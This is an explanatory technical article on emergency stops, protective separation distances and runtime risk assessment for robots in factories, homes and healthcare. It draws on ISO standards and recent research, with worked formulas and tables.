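# Emergency stops and runtime risk assessment for robots in factories, homes and healthcare

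## What stops a robot, and what decides when

A robot that works near people can hurt them by hitting them, pinning them against a wall, dropping what it carries or falling over. Engineers first reduce these dangers through design, using light arms, rounded edges, low speeds and fences. For the danger that remains, the robot needs a way to stop, and a person or a program has to judge when stopping is necessary. The robot also needs an alternative action for situations where standing still would be dangerous.

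The factory arm, a chain of motor-driven joints with a tool at the end, is the simplest example of what stops a robot and what decides when. Standing still is safe for most arms, and engineers have worked out detailed rules for stopping them.

### The button and the automatic stop

An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers, usually with a red button. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger it. The button must work at all times and override every other function, but it must not disable protections such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The stop lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

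ISO also requires that a person should be able to decide whether to press the button without thinking about what the stop will cause. Designers can meet this requirement easily for an arm bolted to the floor, but much less easily for a robot that falls when it loses power or one that holds an instrument inside a patient. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

A protective stop is one that the robot's safety system triggers automatically. A 2020 draft of ISO 10218-1, a standard for industrial robots, described it as an interruption that ends motion for safeguarding purposes and keeps the program's logic so that work can restart easily. The usual trigger is a sensor at the edge of the robot's space, such as a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) or a laser scanner that sweeps the floor.

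Safety engineers rely on the protective stop and keep the emergency stop button in reserve. ISO (1996) recommended the emergency stop as "a backup measure (e.g. in case of failure)", and the 2015 edition forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. This is because the button helps only if someone is watching, recognises the danger, can reach the button and presses it in time, and a person pinned by the robot may be the least able to do so. A working light curtain triggers a protective stop without anyone having to notice the danger or act.

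When a stop depends on a person, designers try to make it rely on reflexes rather than judgement. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work beside people, describes a hand-held control unit with a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if the operator lets go in surprise or clenches in panic. According to the company, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 makes such a switch compulsory.

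### Three ways to bring an arm to rest

The arm can stop in more than one way, whoever or whatever triggers the stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table shows how Universal Robots uses them, based on the company's FAQ and *Glossary*.

| Stop category | Motor power | Movement while stopping | Usual trigger on these arms |
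|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can; the arm may leave its programmed path | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | On during braking, then off | The arm stays on its programmed path | The emergency stop button |
| 2 | On throughout | The arm stops under control and holds its position | A scanner or light curtain |

A newcomer might expect the red button to cut the power immediately. On these arms it does not, because an immediate cut gives up control of the movement. The joints then brake independently and the tool can swing somewhere nobody planned. A category 1 stop keeps the tool on its programmed path until it is still. Category 0 makes sense when the controller itself may be at fault, since nobody should then trust it to do the braking. (Universal Robots gives either category 0 or category 1 as the response to a fault or a breached limit.)

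A Category 2 stop suits interruptions that happen many times a day. When a worker steps in, the arm stops but its motors stay on. The safety system checks that the arm stays still, a condition called monitored standstill. Work resumes when the worker leaves, either automatically or after a manual reset.

The trigger alone does not determine the stop category. On another manufacturer's arm, the installer can select category 0 or category 1 for both emergency and protective stops, according to the manual chapter *Robot stopping functions*. Knowing that a robot has an emergency stop is therefore not enough to predict what its motors will do when someone presses the button.

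### How quickly it stops, and how dependably

After a hazard appears, a robot arm takes time to react and then time to stop. Reaction time runs from the appearance of the hazard to the start of braking, and includes the time the sensor takes to detect the hazard and the electronics take to respond. Stopping time runs from the start of braking to standstill. Manufacturers do not all measure stopping time from the same point. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* measures it from the stop signal to a complete halt, so it includes any delay between the signal and braking.

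Elibot's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance* reports how long a small arm takes to stop when it carries its maximum load of 6 kilograms and its joints are turning at 180 degrees per second. The base joint took 210 milliseconds, the elbow 350 and the shoulder 500. The shoulder, tested with the arm moving downward, turned another 0.60 radians before stopping, which moves the tool 60 centimetres for every metre between the shoulder and the tool. A person can keep walking towards the arm while the safety system reacts and while the arm stops, so factory engineers use both times to calculate a minimum separation distance.

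A robot's safe state is the condition it should end up in. For an arm, this usually means staying still with the brakes on. For other robots, it may mean sitting down or withdrawing from a person's mouth. The 2020 ISO draft takes its definition from the general standard on the safety of electronic systems. According to a note there, some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the machine. For example, cutting power to a robot balancing on two legs ends its safe state.

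A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. The emergency stop is one, and so are the limits on an arm's speed, force and reach if people depend on them for protection. Universal Robots counts four safety functions named in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 and fifteen defined in the 2025 edition.

Engineers use a performance level, or PL, to rate how reliably a control system carries out such a function, on a scale from a to e. The level is based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and e is the most reliable, according to the switch maker IDEC. Designers choose the level a machine needs by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury could be serious and exposure is frequent, the machine needs PL d when escape is possible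 under some conditions and PL e when it is hardly possible.

Universal Robots reports PL d for its safety functions. That level covers 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to a chart published by the compliance site Certifico. This is one such failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running, compared with one to eleven years for PL a. If 100,000 arms ran day and night at the lowest failure rate in the PL d range, about 88 safety functions of a given type would fail dangerously each year, though a failure hurts someone only if it happens when that function is needed.

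Universal Robots reaches PL d with two independent safety channels that check each other, so a single fault cannot disable the function. This rating covers only the robot. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) puts the arm's contribution to the protective stop's failure rate at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the installer has to add the failure probability of the scanner or light curtain. The total measures only how likely the equipment is to work when needed, not whether the scanner covers the place where a child is standing or whether a camera system can distinguish a knife from a spoon.

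### Judging risk once, or again and again

Before a robot arm starts work, the integrator, the company that fits the arm with a tool and builds it into a workplace, must carry out a risk assessment. The integrator specifies what the machine will do, identifies the hazards, estimates the severity and probability of harm, judges whether the protective measures have reduced the risk enough, and documents the result. The manufacturer cannot do this in advance because the danger depends on the job. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 addressed to integrators, contrasts an arm that handles a small hot metal bolt with one that handles a large box of paper tissues.

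This kind of assessment is valid only while the conditions it describes stay the same. If the workplace changes, someone has to notice and repeat the assessment.

Some factory systems already adjust to events as they happen, but the integrator chooses all the possible responses beforehand, as part of a fixed risk assessment. The UR10e arm, for example, can store two sets of limits, normal and reduced. A scanner that detects a person in an outer zone can switch the arm to the reduced limits, which take effect within 500 milliseconds. A person entering an inner zone can trigger a protective stop.

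In dynamic risk assessment, a program repeatedly calculates the likelihood and severity of harm while the robot works, using what the robot observes, such as who is near, how fast they are moving and what the tool is holding. The robot can then keep working at full speed when a nearby person is in no danger, and slow down for a dangerous combination of circumstances that nobody specified in advance.

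The drawback of estimating risk at runtime is that the estimate can be wrong in the middle of a task. A false alarm stops the robot needlessly, and frequent ones give people a reason to switch the system off. A missed failure lets the harm happen. Any test of such a program has to count both errors, because a program can avoid every missed failure by always raising the alarm, or every false alarm by never raising it.

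Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, go further and argue that reliability should be a continuing process, not the outcome of a single certification. They mean robots that run on learned models, whose designers cannot check every situation beforehand. Their paper is a research agenda, and much of what it proposes is not yet a finished product.

### Three layers, and who may overrule whom

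The equipment described so far falls into three layers. The bottom layer is the stop. The middle layer is risk assessment, which is done while the robot is operating by a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot and raises an alarm or intervenes. The top layer is replanning. When the task cannot safely continue, the robot carries out a fallback, an action that takes it to a safe state.

A fallback can be a small movement. When the UR10e exceeds its force limit, the arm stops, backs off to a position where the force was within the limit, and stops again. If the arm has pressed someone against a table, stopping alone would leave them pinned. Zheng and colleagues list larger fallbacks for robots with learned controllers, including switching to a more limited mode, staying within a smaller area and asking a human for help.

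Good performance in one layer does not guarantee it in another, since a monitor may detect a problem in time while the robot has nowhere safe to go. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat recoverability as separate from robustness, arguing that a robot usually cannot undo a physical action. They propose measuring recoverability by how often and how quickly a robot's fallback routines succeed after engineers deliberately introduce faults.

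The layers also need an order of authority. The software that makes a robot useful tends to be large and hard to verify, above all when it includes a learned model. Engineers do not try to prove that such software will never issue a dangerous command. They usually let it drive the robot while a much simpler controller, which they can test thoroughly, holds the power to overrule it. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It works in a loop:

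1. The complex controller proposes or carries out the next movement.
2. A checker works out whether the simple controller could still bring the robot to a safe state from where that movement leads.
3. If it could, the complex controller carries on. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The UR10e uses a simple version of the same idea. Its ordinary control software continuously calculates how long the arm would take to stop from its current motion, and slows the arm if that time approaches a set limit. A separate safety function repeats the calculation and cuts the power with a category 0 stop if the stopping time exceeds the limit. This check depends only on how the arm moves and brakes, whatever the task.

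Two conditions limit what the arrangement can guarantee. The simple controller must take over while recovery is still possible, so the checker must look ahead at least as far as the recovery time. The checker must also be able to measure what makes the situation dangerous. It can easily measure joint speed, for example, but cannot easily tell whether the cup in the gripper holds boiling water. On an arm, the simple controller can be little more than a power switch and brakes. On a robot that has to keep its balance, it must be able to control a moving body, which makes it larger and harder to verify.

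### Open environments and three kinds of novelty

The factory rules depend on controlling who is present. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the manufacturer's part of the current ISO 10218, describes an industrial environment as one that excludes the public and admits only working adults. The part for integrators does not cover medical and healthcare uses, consumer products, or service robots in places the public can enter. A robot in a restaurant, a kitchen or an operating theatre therefore falls outside the standard, even if its joints are identical to those of a factory arm.

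This matters more as robots spread. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that they have reached restaurants, farms and delivery services. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025), by Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, says that pressing the emergency stop button solves the problem in a closed environment such as a factory, but that in a home or café people and robots have to carry on living together afterwards. This somewhat overstates what the button can do, since even factory engineers treat it as a backup. Still, a robot that stops in a home may well be blocking a doorway or holding a hot pan, with no trained operator nearby.

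An environment is open to the extent that designers cannot list in advance what the robot will meet there. The things missing from the list fall into three kinds, which correspond to the unforeseen environments, changing human interactions and degraded sensors that Zheng and colleagues warn of:

- **New objects or places.** The robot meets a glass table its sensors barely register, or a kitchen laid out like none in its training data.
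- **New human behaviour.** A child hangs on the arm, or a customer reaches across it to take a plate.
- **Faults in the robot itself.** A joint jams, a camera drifts out of alignment, or a brake wears down.

Factories use performance levels and duplicate channels to address faults in the robot, at least in the parts that carry out safety functions. They guard against unfamiliar objects and unpredictable people mainly by keeping them out. Without fences and trained workers, the stop circuit is just as reliable, but the robot has to recognise far more situations in which to use it.

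Nobody has yet shown that robots can recover from unanticipated failures in general. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the AEI Team's survey of robots built on large learned models, finds no general guarantee that a robot will do so in every home or workplace it might enter. The demonstrations it covers mostly involve a limited set of tasks, short deployments or controlled surroundings.

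A good test result for one kind of novelty does not carry over to the others. Researchers can test a monitor in a hundred unfamiliar kitchens and still not know how it responds when a wrist joint seizes, because the camera image may look normal while the arm no longer follows the controller's commands. A robot that copes with a jammed joint may likewise be unable to respond safely to a toddler. When a research team reports that its system works in "unseen" conditions, readers still need to know which of the three kinds of novelty the team tested, and how large the change was.

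## A factory arm that stops before a person can reach it

A fence keeps people away from a factory arm, but it also prevents workers from loading parts or working on the same product while the arm moves. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors that measure the distance to the nearest person. The arm slows as that person approaches, stops before they can touch it, and speeds up again when they walk away.

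A common layout uses the two zones described earlier, an outer one for slowing the arm (the warning field) and an inner one for stopping it (the protective field). *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes working factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors both fields. The arm slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field. If the protective field is too small, the person reaches the arm before it has stopped.

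### Where the time goes

A stop signal passes through several devices before the brakes engage. First, the scanner or light curtain detects the person. An input module filters out electrical noise and passes the signal to the safety controller, a computer with built-in self-checks that runs its program in a repeating cycle. A signal that arrives just after a cycle has begun waits for the next one. The controller then sends the stop command to the robot.

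Using data sheets, settings and their own measurements, Siemens engineers timed these stages at 11 milliseconds for the light curtain, 4 to 10 for the input module and 15 to 40 for the safety controller, or 61 milliseconds at worst (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). A wireless link to the robot usually added another 30 to 39 milliseconds. Their robot walks, so its stopping time does not apply to an arm, but the small Elibot arm described earlier took 210 to 500 milliseconds to stop. With a light curtain, braking therefore takes most of the time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover 10 centimetres while the electronics respond and 80 centimetres while such an arm brakes.

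Reaction time matters more when a system uses cameras and learned models. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four kinds of model that find people in images from a colour-and-depth camera. They timed how long the robot took to slow to its reduced speed after its controller flashed a light bulb in view of the camera. The longest delays came when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. Bricher and Müller allowed up to 1.4 metres for the distance a person could walk during the delay, which corresponds to nearly 0.9 seconds.

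### The protective distance

To find the distance an arm needs, engineers assume the worst case: the person walks straight at the arm while the arm moves straight at the person. The person keeps walking until the arm is still. The arm carries on at its current speed during the reaction time and then covers a further distance while braking. Adding these movements and two allowances for imperfect sensing gives the protective separation distance:

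S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the arm's speed towards the person, T_r the reaction time, T_s the stopping time and S_s the braking distance. If the arm slows at a steady rate, S_s is half of v_r times T_s. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensed area before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for people and robots sharing a workspace.

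The table uses an illustrative arm with v_h at 1.6 metres per second, v_r at 1.0 metres per second and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. The last column shows the same arm when a slow perception model adds half a second to the reaction time.

| Part of the distance | Term | T_r = 0.1 s | T_r = 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the arm is still | v_h(T_r + T_s) | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | v_r·T_r | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
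| Arm's travel while braking | S_s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion distance | C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty | Z | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Protective distance | S | 1.15 m | 2.45 m |

Each second of delay adds v_h + v_r, or 2.6 metres, to the protective distance, so half a second adds 1.3 metres. If the protective field were a full circle, its area would grow from about 4 to 19 square metres. Slowing the arm, even to a crawl, would not restore the original distance of 1.15 metres, because the person alone walks 0.96 metres in 0.6 seconds and the two allowances bring the total above 1.15.

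Light curtains have a shorter formula, S = K·T + C, from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place safeguards. S is the minimum distance from the hazard, and T is the total time from detection to standstill. K is the approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. C equals 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres needs an extra 128 millimetres because a hand can slip some way between its beams. The formula needs no term for the arm's own travel if engineers measure from the edge of the space the arm can reach.

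The calculated distance depends on its inputs, and some published examples use optimistic ones. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second, before any allowance for the sensor. It assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which is two cycles of the robot's controller, and a braking distance of 5 centimetres. But an arm that brakes steadily from that speed in the stated 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, long enough for the person to walk 0.85 metres.

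The assumed walking speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) set it at 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. With the paper's reaction and stopping times, this shortened the distance by 18 centimetres. That speed is reasonable for someone standing at a table, but it does not cover a person who walks in from outside.

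A distance that was right on the day of installation can also become too short. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose reaction slows by 60 milliseconds, whose braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and whose sensors need another 10 centimetres of allowance. The required distance rises by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase and slower reaction for 0.156 metres. A person 2 metres away would then be 0.86 metres too close, but a scanner still set to the original limit of just under 2 metres would not react.

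### Making the distance shorter

Most factories set the protective field once, for the worst case, and this slows production. If the field is large, the arm stops even for people who are only walking past. A smaller field causes fewer of these stops, but the arm must then move more slowly or brake harder, and an arm with a heavy load can brake only so hard before it strains its drives or the workpiece.

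Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, looked for the best compromise between stops and slower movement in two cells at two companies. A camera recorded where people went over several shifts and distinguished those working at the cell from those passing by. The program replayed the recorded paths against each permitted field size and counted the stops each would have caused. It then recommended the size with the least total time lost to stops and slower movement.

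In the cell reported in detail, the protective distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Average productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent. The shorter distance did not depend on workers keeping to their usual paths, because every candidate size still had to satisfy the distance formula with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second. The recordings were used only to find which of the acceptable sizes reduced productivity least. The researchers acknowledge that two cells are too few to show what other factories would gain.

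The researchers could not get any company beyond the first two to agree to a trial, partly because of data protection and partly because any change to an approved cell requires a new risk assessment. They cite an earlier survey of German integrators in which 75 per cent said safety standards limited what their robots could achieve, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation.

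Larger savings are possible if the distance changes from moment to moment. The arm needs less room when it moves slowly, so a controller can rearrange the formula to calculate the highest speed the current gap allows. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a minimum gap of 0.25 metres. With those settings, the arm can approach a person 2 metres away at up to 1.4 metres per second, and a person 1.15 metres away at up to 0.7. It has to stand still when the person is 0.49 metres away.

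This rule still treats everyone as walking straight at the arm at 1.6 metres per second, even someone who is slowing down or turning away. Parma and colleagues replaced that assumption with a prediction based on the person's measured speed and acceleration. Their controller calculates 500 times a second how close the person and the arm would come if the arm began emergency braking at that moment. If that distance is less than the minimum gap, the controller slows the arm or moves it aside, within a limited distance of its planned path.

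The researchers compared the two methods in simulation, using recorded human movements and a pick-and-place task that ran for 15,000 seconds. With the standard rule, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and finished 41 laps. With prediction, it averaged 81 per cent and finished 789 laps, though it missed about 7 per cent of the points on its route. A third version without the limit on sideways movement finished 994 laps but missed 37 per cent of its points and swung into the operator's space.

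The nineteenfold gain overstates what a factory could expect, because people in that setting were near the arm so often that the standard rule almost halted production. For comparison, Bajrami and colleagues cite an earlier method by Scalera and colleagues that adjusts the zones during operation. That method cut total task time by up to 60.8 per cent compared with a fixed zone and 26.5 per cent compared with another adjustable one, but the tests assumed near-perfect knowledge of where the person was.

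Other researchers calculate every position that the person and the arm could reach in the next moments and let the arm continue as long as the two sets do not overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), such methods let the arm keep working while a person is about 0.2 metres away. They require continuous measurements of the person's whole body, so the shorter distance depends on much better sensing.

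Measured stopping times can justify a shorter distance too, provided they cover everything from the person entering the danger zone to the robot stopping. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), researchers had assumed 400 milliseconds for a stop that cuts the power. Their robot instead stopped under control and held its position, which took less than 86 milliseconds on average. This does not support their conclusion that the robot was guaranteed to stop before a collision, because they averaged 20 entries into the danger zone in each test and started timing only after the camera system had found the person and sent its message.

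### Letting the arm touch people, but gently

Power and force limiting is an alternative that allows the arm to touch a person. The arm moves slowly enough, and stops quickly enough when it touches something, to keep the force and pressure of a collision below set limits. ISO/TS 15066 lists such limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. It distinguishes transient contact, in which the struck body part can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm clamps the body part against something.

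Engineers have to test these limits for each task, since the same arm is more dangerous with a pointed tool. Bricher and Müller drove a KUKA arm into a force-measuring device ten times at each of five speeds. The arm stopped when the external load on any joint exceeded 20 newton metres. The force of the blow set the speed limit for movements towards a person, but pressure also mattered for downward movements that could squeeze a hand. They used the results to derive a maximum speed for each part of the body.

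Separation monitoring lets the arm move fast but fails if the sensor misses someone. Force limiting works even when no sensor detects the person, but the arm must always move slowly, and limiting its force doesn't prevent burns from a tool such as a hot soldering iron.

Some systems therefore use both. Bricher and Müller let their arm work at up to 1.6 metres per second when people were far away, and slowed it to the speed limit for contact with whichever body part came too close. While a worker did other jobs on the same engine block, the arm tightened three screws up to 15 per cent faster than with an ordinary laser scanner, which could not tell body parts apart and so always imposed the lowest speed. The researchers left braking distance out of their formula because the arm was meant to slow down, not stop, so the separation distance they calculated ensures only that the arm is slow by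 the time it touches someone.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar combination on a live production line. Two unfenced arms from the Korean company Neuromeka inserted and soldered cables in electric motors while a learned model detected obstacles in laser measurements of their surroundings. The arms stopped if an obstacle was in the working area, and slowed to 70 per cent of normal speed if it was in a band reaching 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table.

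A walking person crosses 0.6 metres in under 0.4 seconds, so a band this narrow leaves little time to stop. The design therefore relies on low speed to soften any contact. The arms made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, about 24 minutes longer than at their uninterrupted pace of 159 seconds per motor, because of safety pauses and other delays. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and do not present it as a certified safety system.

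### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

Until 2025, integrators who wanted people and arms to share a space had to combine ISO 10218, the general robot standard, with a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 named the ways of sharing a space but gave few details. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066. The formula for the protective distance is now in a binding annex. The table of contact limits remains in an advisory annex, but integrators who rely on those limits must now measure force and pressure.

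The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be developed and checked as collaborative, because the danger depends on the job as well as the arm. So a buyer can no longer treat the label on an arm as evidence that people can safely work beside it.

An arm that weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second is Class I, and its safety functions generally need only performance level b. An arm that exceeds any of these limits is Class II and needs level d, which the 2011 edition required of all robots.

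Other changes directly affect the distance calculation. Hartmann and colleagues list new safety functions that limit an arm's stopping time and distance, and a requirement that the instruction handbook give response times. A binding annex sets out how manufacturers must measure stopping time and distance, which should make their figures easier to compare. The standard also covers cybersecurity for the first time, since an intruder who can change a safety setting over a network can shorten the protective distance. European standards bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

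### People who are hidden, running or not recognised

The distance formula protects a person if the sensor detects them at distance S or farther and they approach no faster than v_h, but either condition can fail.

Someone who steps out from behind a stack of pallets may be much closer than S when the sensor first detects them. If a person appears 0.6 metres from the illustrative arm, which has a 0.1-second reaction time, and walks towards it, they meet after about a quarter of a second, with the arm still moving at half its original speed. A larger protective field does not help if the pallets block the sensor's view. Engineers deal with this by closing off approaches that the sensor cannot cover. Ding and colleagues, for example, used a conveyor to block most of the edge of their cell and put the light curtain across the one open side.

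A running person moves faster than the assumed speed. At 4 metres per second, a person covers 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the illustrative arm needs to react and stop, so the required distance rises from 1.15 to 2.11 metres. The standards do not require engineers to plan for running, an omission that is easier to justify in a factory with trained adults than in a place with children.

Parma and colleagues tested their controller, which measures people's speed, on a real UR10e. When a person approached quickly, the predicted gap sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards them. The controller braked or reversed the arm, but the arm could not change direction at once. They suggest a larger minimum gap, which would lose some of the production gained through prediction. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" holds only while the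 person moves roughly as predicted.

A light curtain triggers a stop when anything interrupts a beam, whether a person or a passing trolley. Learned models can tell the two apart and avoid some of these false alarms, but they can also miss the person. Bricher and Müller checked their models against a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a volunteer's body. Up to 4 metres from the camera, the best model placed body parts to within 15 centimetres in depth. At 6 metres, errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre. Models that located individual joints performed poorly on partly hidden limbs and, at a distance, on the outstretched arms of a seated person. The model that looked for whole bodies missed the person entirely in certain poses.

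Engineers can add a 15-centimetre error to Z, but no allowance in Z helps when the camera misses a person, because the controller then has no distance to compare with S and the arm continues at full speed. Calculating the likelihood of harm instead of a fixed distance would have the same problem if it used the same camera.

Bajrami and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping their camera out of the stop circuit. The camera system recommended a field size, a safety engineer reviewed the recommendation, and the laser scanner alone triggered stops. If the camera failed to detect someone, the recommended setting might reduce production more, but the arm would still stop for that person. The two companies allowed the camera into their cells only on this condition. Letting a camera adjust the field during work would require a safety-rated perception system, which the researchers expect to be considerably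 harder to build. Parma and colleagues report that certified systems that track people in real time have begun to reach the market, but their own experiments used an ordinary depth camera, with a radar sensor to check the operator's position.

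## Robot cells that recalculate risk while they work

Dynamic risk assessment accounts for circumstances that a separation rule leaves out, such as whether the arm is carrying a sponge or a blade and whether the worker is watching the arm or reading a label.

In the simplest version, a program multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and compares the product with a limit. For example, an arm might carry a sharp part past a worker, with the limit set at 0.05. At normal speed, the program puts the probability of contact at 0.02 and rates the likely injury 7 out of 10, so the risk is 0.14, which is above the limit. The program then calculates the risk of moving more slowly, which would give the worker more time to step back and cause a shallower cut. The probability falls to 0.005 and the severity to 5, giving a risk of 0.025, so the robot slows instead of stopping. If no speed met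 the limit, the robot would have to stop or take another route.

These probabilities are far too high for a real cell. An arm that made the slower pass 1,000 times in a shift would touch the worker about five times. A limit therefore means little unless the designer specifies whether it applies to one pass, one hour or one year.

### Service robots, medicine and hot stoves

The idea of keeping a robot's plans below a risk limit predates today's learned controllers. In 2009, Voos and Ertle proposed a service robot in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots* that assesses the risk of each situation it expects to encounter and looks for a plan that keeps every situation below the limit. They distinguished physical risk, such as a collision, from deliberative risk, which comes from a harmful decision like bringing someone the wrong medicine.

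Voos and Ertle tested runtime risk assessment on a small wheeled robot with an arm. As the robot approached a person, the physical risk rose and the controller slowed the robot. Seven seconds into the test, the robot received an order to deliver medicine in a yellow box. The deliberative risk was high at first because poor light made the colour of the box uncertain, and it fell as the light improved. They presented this single scenario as a first proof of concept.

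*Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* (Ertle, Voos and Söffker, 2010) defined risk as severity times probability and stored hazards as general rules, each with a condition and a formula. For example, one rule applies when a plastic object is near a source of heat, and its formula might set the risk at 1 when they touch, falling linearly to 0 when they are 50 centimetres apart. Another rule raises the risk when a robot carrying hot liquid drives quickly towards a person.

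They demonstrated the rules in a simulated grid world, where the program recognised every object correctly and the risk values were only examples. Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, later connected such rules to a robot's planner and tested the two together in simulations and one robot experiment.

### Calculating the risk of a learned controller

When a robot learns its movements, engineers cannot work out from its program what it will do or which parts it will strain. Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024), in *Concept*, at the University of Stuttgart, proposed observing the controller in simulation and building a risk model from its behaviour. Their example is an arm that has learned to move a test tube. The method has five blocks:

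1. **Data logging** records the position and speed of each joint during the simulation.
2. **Skill detection** uses a learned model to label each stretch of the recording as a skill, such as moving, picking or carrying.
3. **Behavioural analysis** lists the skills in order, with the parts each one uses and how long and how hard those parts work.
4. **Risk model generation** combines this list with failure probabilities that experts supply for the parts. It builds a fault tree for each skill, a diagram of the part failures that would make the skill fail, and links the trees in the order of the skills.
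5. **The risk model solver** calculates the probability that the whole task fails.

A skill that needs several parts and has no spares fails if any one of them fails. If a skill has two cameras and needs only one, a camera fault stops it only when both fail. For independent cameras that each fail with probability 0.01, the probability of that is 0.0001. If a task needs four skills, and each fails independently with probability 0.001, the arm finishes the task with probability 0.999⁴, or about 0.996.

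Grimmeisen and colleagues presented a concept without test results. It mainly covers hardware failures and assesses the controller before it works near anyone. The University of Stuttgart's *Georgios Katranis* page describes a related aim of automatically repeating the risk analysis before every software update, since each update can change how a robot behaves.

### A hazard score for every moment

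A different method from the same institute scores the scene around the arm, including the person. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, developed it with the company Proximity Robotics and BAuA, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. For each frame of a recording, a program measures the distances between the person's limbs and the parts of the arm, the arm's velocity, and the direction of the person's head. It converts these measurements into three indicators between 0 and 1:

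- **Distance:** r_D = e^(−α(d − d_min)), where d is the distance between person and robot. The indicator is 1 at the minimum distance d_min or closer, and 0 beyond the arm's reach. A larger α makes it fall faster with distance.
- **Velocity:** r_V = ¾·((v − V_min)/(V_max − V_min))² + ¼·(1 + cos θ)/2, where v is the arm's speed and θ the angle between its motion and the direction straight at the person. V_min is typically 250 millimetres per second, and below it the indicator is 0.
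- **Head direction:** r_H = 1 − e^(−(φ/c)²), where φ is the angle between where the person is facing and the robot's tool. The constant c sets how quickly the indicator rises as the head turns away. From 90 degrees onwards, the method treats it as 1.

The total is a weighted average, H = (r_D + r_V + 2r_H)/4. Head direction counts double because it is the only indicator that describes the person's behaviour. The total is zero when the arm moves more slowly than V_min or the person is out of reach. (The paper prints the distance condition the other way round, apparently by mistake, since its own distance formula gives zero beyond the arm's reach.)

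The table shows the formulas applied to four illustrative scenes. The assumed values are a d_min of 0.3 metres, a reach of 1.3 metres, a V_max of 1 metre per second, an α of 3 per metre and a c of 40 degrees.

| Scene | r_D | r_V | r_H | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 0.6 m away, watching; arm approaching at 0.7 m/s | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| The same, but worker facing 90° away | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
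| Worker 0.3 m away, watching; arm approaching at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Worker 1.2 m away, facing 90° away; arm retreating at 0.3 m/s | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

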